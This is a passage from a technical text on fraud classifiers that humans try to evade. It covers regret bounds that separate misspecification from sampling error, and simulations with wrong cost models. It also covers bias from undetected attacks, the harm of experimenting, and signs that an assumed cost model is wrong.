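Lin and Zrnic's error bound separates this kind of mistake from the effect of having too little data. Write R(f) for the true error of classifier f once people have responded. Let R\*(f) be the error predicted by the response model that the defender would fit with unlimited data, and R̂(f) the error predicted by the model fitted to the n observations available. Then

misspecification error = the largest difference between R\*(f) and R(f) for any classifier f,

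sampling error = the largest difference between R\*(f) and R̂(f) for any classifier f,

regret ≤ 2 × (misspecification error + sampling error).

The result follows because the fitted model's prediction for any classifier is wrong by at most the sum of the two errors. At worst, the model overestimates the chosen classifier's performance by that amount and underestimates the best classifier's by the same amount.

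Under fairly mild conditions, the sampling error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, while the misspecification error stays the same. If the misspecification error is 2 points and the sampling error is 6 with 1,000 observations, the regret is at most 16 points. With 16,000 observations the limit falls to 7 points, but no amount of data can bring it below 4. A defender whose results have stopped improving with more data therefore needs a different model.

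If 5% of people behave arbitrarily and the model is right about everyone else, the misspecification error is at most 5 points and adds at most 10 points to the limit. A method that does not model how people respond avoids misspecification but can need far more data. For one such method and a classifier with ten parameters, halving the bound on regret takes about 2,000 times as many observations, whereas halving the sampling error takes four times as many.

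Lin and Zrnic tested a wrong cost function in a simulation with five features. The true cost grew with the size of a change raised to the power 2, 2.5 or 3, but the model always assumed 2. Regret fell quickly in all three cases, approaching zero when the true power was 2 but levelling off above zero when it was 2.5 or 3. A method with no response model improved slowly. The results are encouraging, but the test was fairly mild because the true cost treated all the features alike, as the model did.

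*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the analysis to the distance between the chosen classifier's parameters and the best ones, under stronger conditions on the loss. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a way to combine fitting with an uncertainty set, in which the defender treats the fitted model as a best guess and optimises for the worst case among similar models.

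A rough cost model can also help a defender who retrains on each new batch of data. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with three features, the most informative of which was also the easiest to manipulate. The table shows the squared error after people respond, for one defender who starts by ignoring manipulation and another who starts with a cost model that doubles every true cost and ignores interactions between features.

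| Times retrained | Started by ignoring manipulation | Started with the wrong costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,961 | 10.8 |
| 1 | 626 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2.5 |

A defender who knew the true costs would get 1.9 immediately. A defender who ignored manipulation needed about 1,000 rounds to get almost that low, even when training on data from every previous round. When the defender trained on only the latest round, the rule never settled because it alternated between giving a high weight and a low weight to the feature that was easy to manipulate.

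### What observed attacks leave out

These methods need a representative record of how people respond, but a fraud team can record only the attacks it detects. Suppose 100 fraudsters evade the classifier with new cards and another 100 with aged accounts. Later checks uncover 80 of the first group and 20 of the second. A defender who concludes from these counts that aged accounts are expensive may give account age more weight, which makes the classifier easier to evade.

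If the defender knew these detection rates, dividing by them would correct the counts (80/0.8 and 20/0.2 are both 100). Carefully reviewing a random sample of accepted payments can give rough estimates of the rates. But Chang and colleagues point out that audits often miss fraud, and that searching for unusual cases may fail when manipulation is common or makes only small changes. Undetected evasions also undermine Dong and colleagues' method, which would count them as correct decisions and learn to accept more of them.

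Adversaries may also deliberately mislead the defender. The methods above assume that people respond only to the current classifier, but an organised group could avoid a low-cost evasion for a few months, wait for the defender to raise its assumed cost, and then use it heavily. When only adversaries manipulate, a sensible precaution is to lower an assumed cost as soon as repeated evasions contradict it, but to raise one only with independent evidence, such as market prices. This is less safe when honest people also respond to the classifier, because cost estimates that are too low can then cause harm too.

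When the adversary's costs drift, using all the observations fits the model to costs that no longer apply, but keeping only the most recent quarter roughly doubles the sampling error. Drift also weakens the guarantee of Dong and colleagues, because its benchmark is the best single filter for the whole period, which may be poor if the costs have changed a lot. As Alhanouti and colleagues emphasise, the classifier can itself change later costs.

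### The harm of experimenting

The classifier in use limits what the defender can learn about the adversary's costs. In the earlier choice between detectors P and Q, a defender who assumed that feature 2 cost $1 chose Q, although P would have been better if the price was $8. Adversaries facing Q do best by changing feature 1 at either price, so the defender can't discover the mistake from their behaviour. To find out the price, the defender would have to use P somewhere for long enough that adversaries adapt to it. If the price is $1, 80% of attacks evade P, compared with 40% for Q, so using P for 5% of attacks raises the overall evasion rate from 40% to 42%.

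This may be acceptable for spam, but not where one bad classifier could do serious damage. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld point out that methods for repeated deployment limit the total loss but guarantee nothing about any single round. Their examples are financial regulation, where repeated changes may be impossible, and education, where experimenting on students may be unethical. A defender who can deploy only once has to rely on an uncertainty set, as in the previous section.

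Before deployment, the defender can gather some evidence by offering paid testers different rewards for evading a copy of the classifier and recording which evasions they consider worthwhile at each level. Björkegren and colleagues similarly paid people to change how they used their phones. Testers may lack access to criminal markets, though, so they could face higher prices than real fraudsters do.

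### Signs that the cost model is wrong

Some observations should prompt the defender to re-estimate the costs without waiting for a scheduled review.

| Sign | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Repeated evasions that cost more than the assumed budget | The budget is too low or the prices are too high |
| Changes to a feature that seemed too expensive to alter | Its relative price is wrong, or adversaries have found a new way to change it |
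| The same card, phone number or device in many attacks | The model charges for each attack something that adversaries buy once |
| More evasions in random reviews than the model predicted | Costs are too high, or the search missed cheaper evasions |
| No sign of an evasion that should be profitable | Its cost is too low, adversaries haven't discovered it, or the defender can't see it |

One expensive evasion may be a mistake or an experiment, but an adversary is unlikely to keep making evasions that lose money. If evasions of every kind cost more than the assumed budget, the defender should suspect that the budget estimate is too low or that the price estimates are generally too high. If the excess comes from one feature, the defender has more likely overestimated that feature's price. After correcting the model, the defender should search again for the cheapest evasions.
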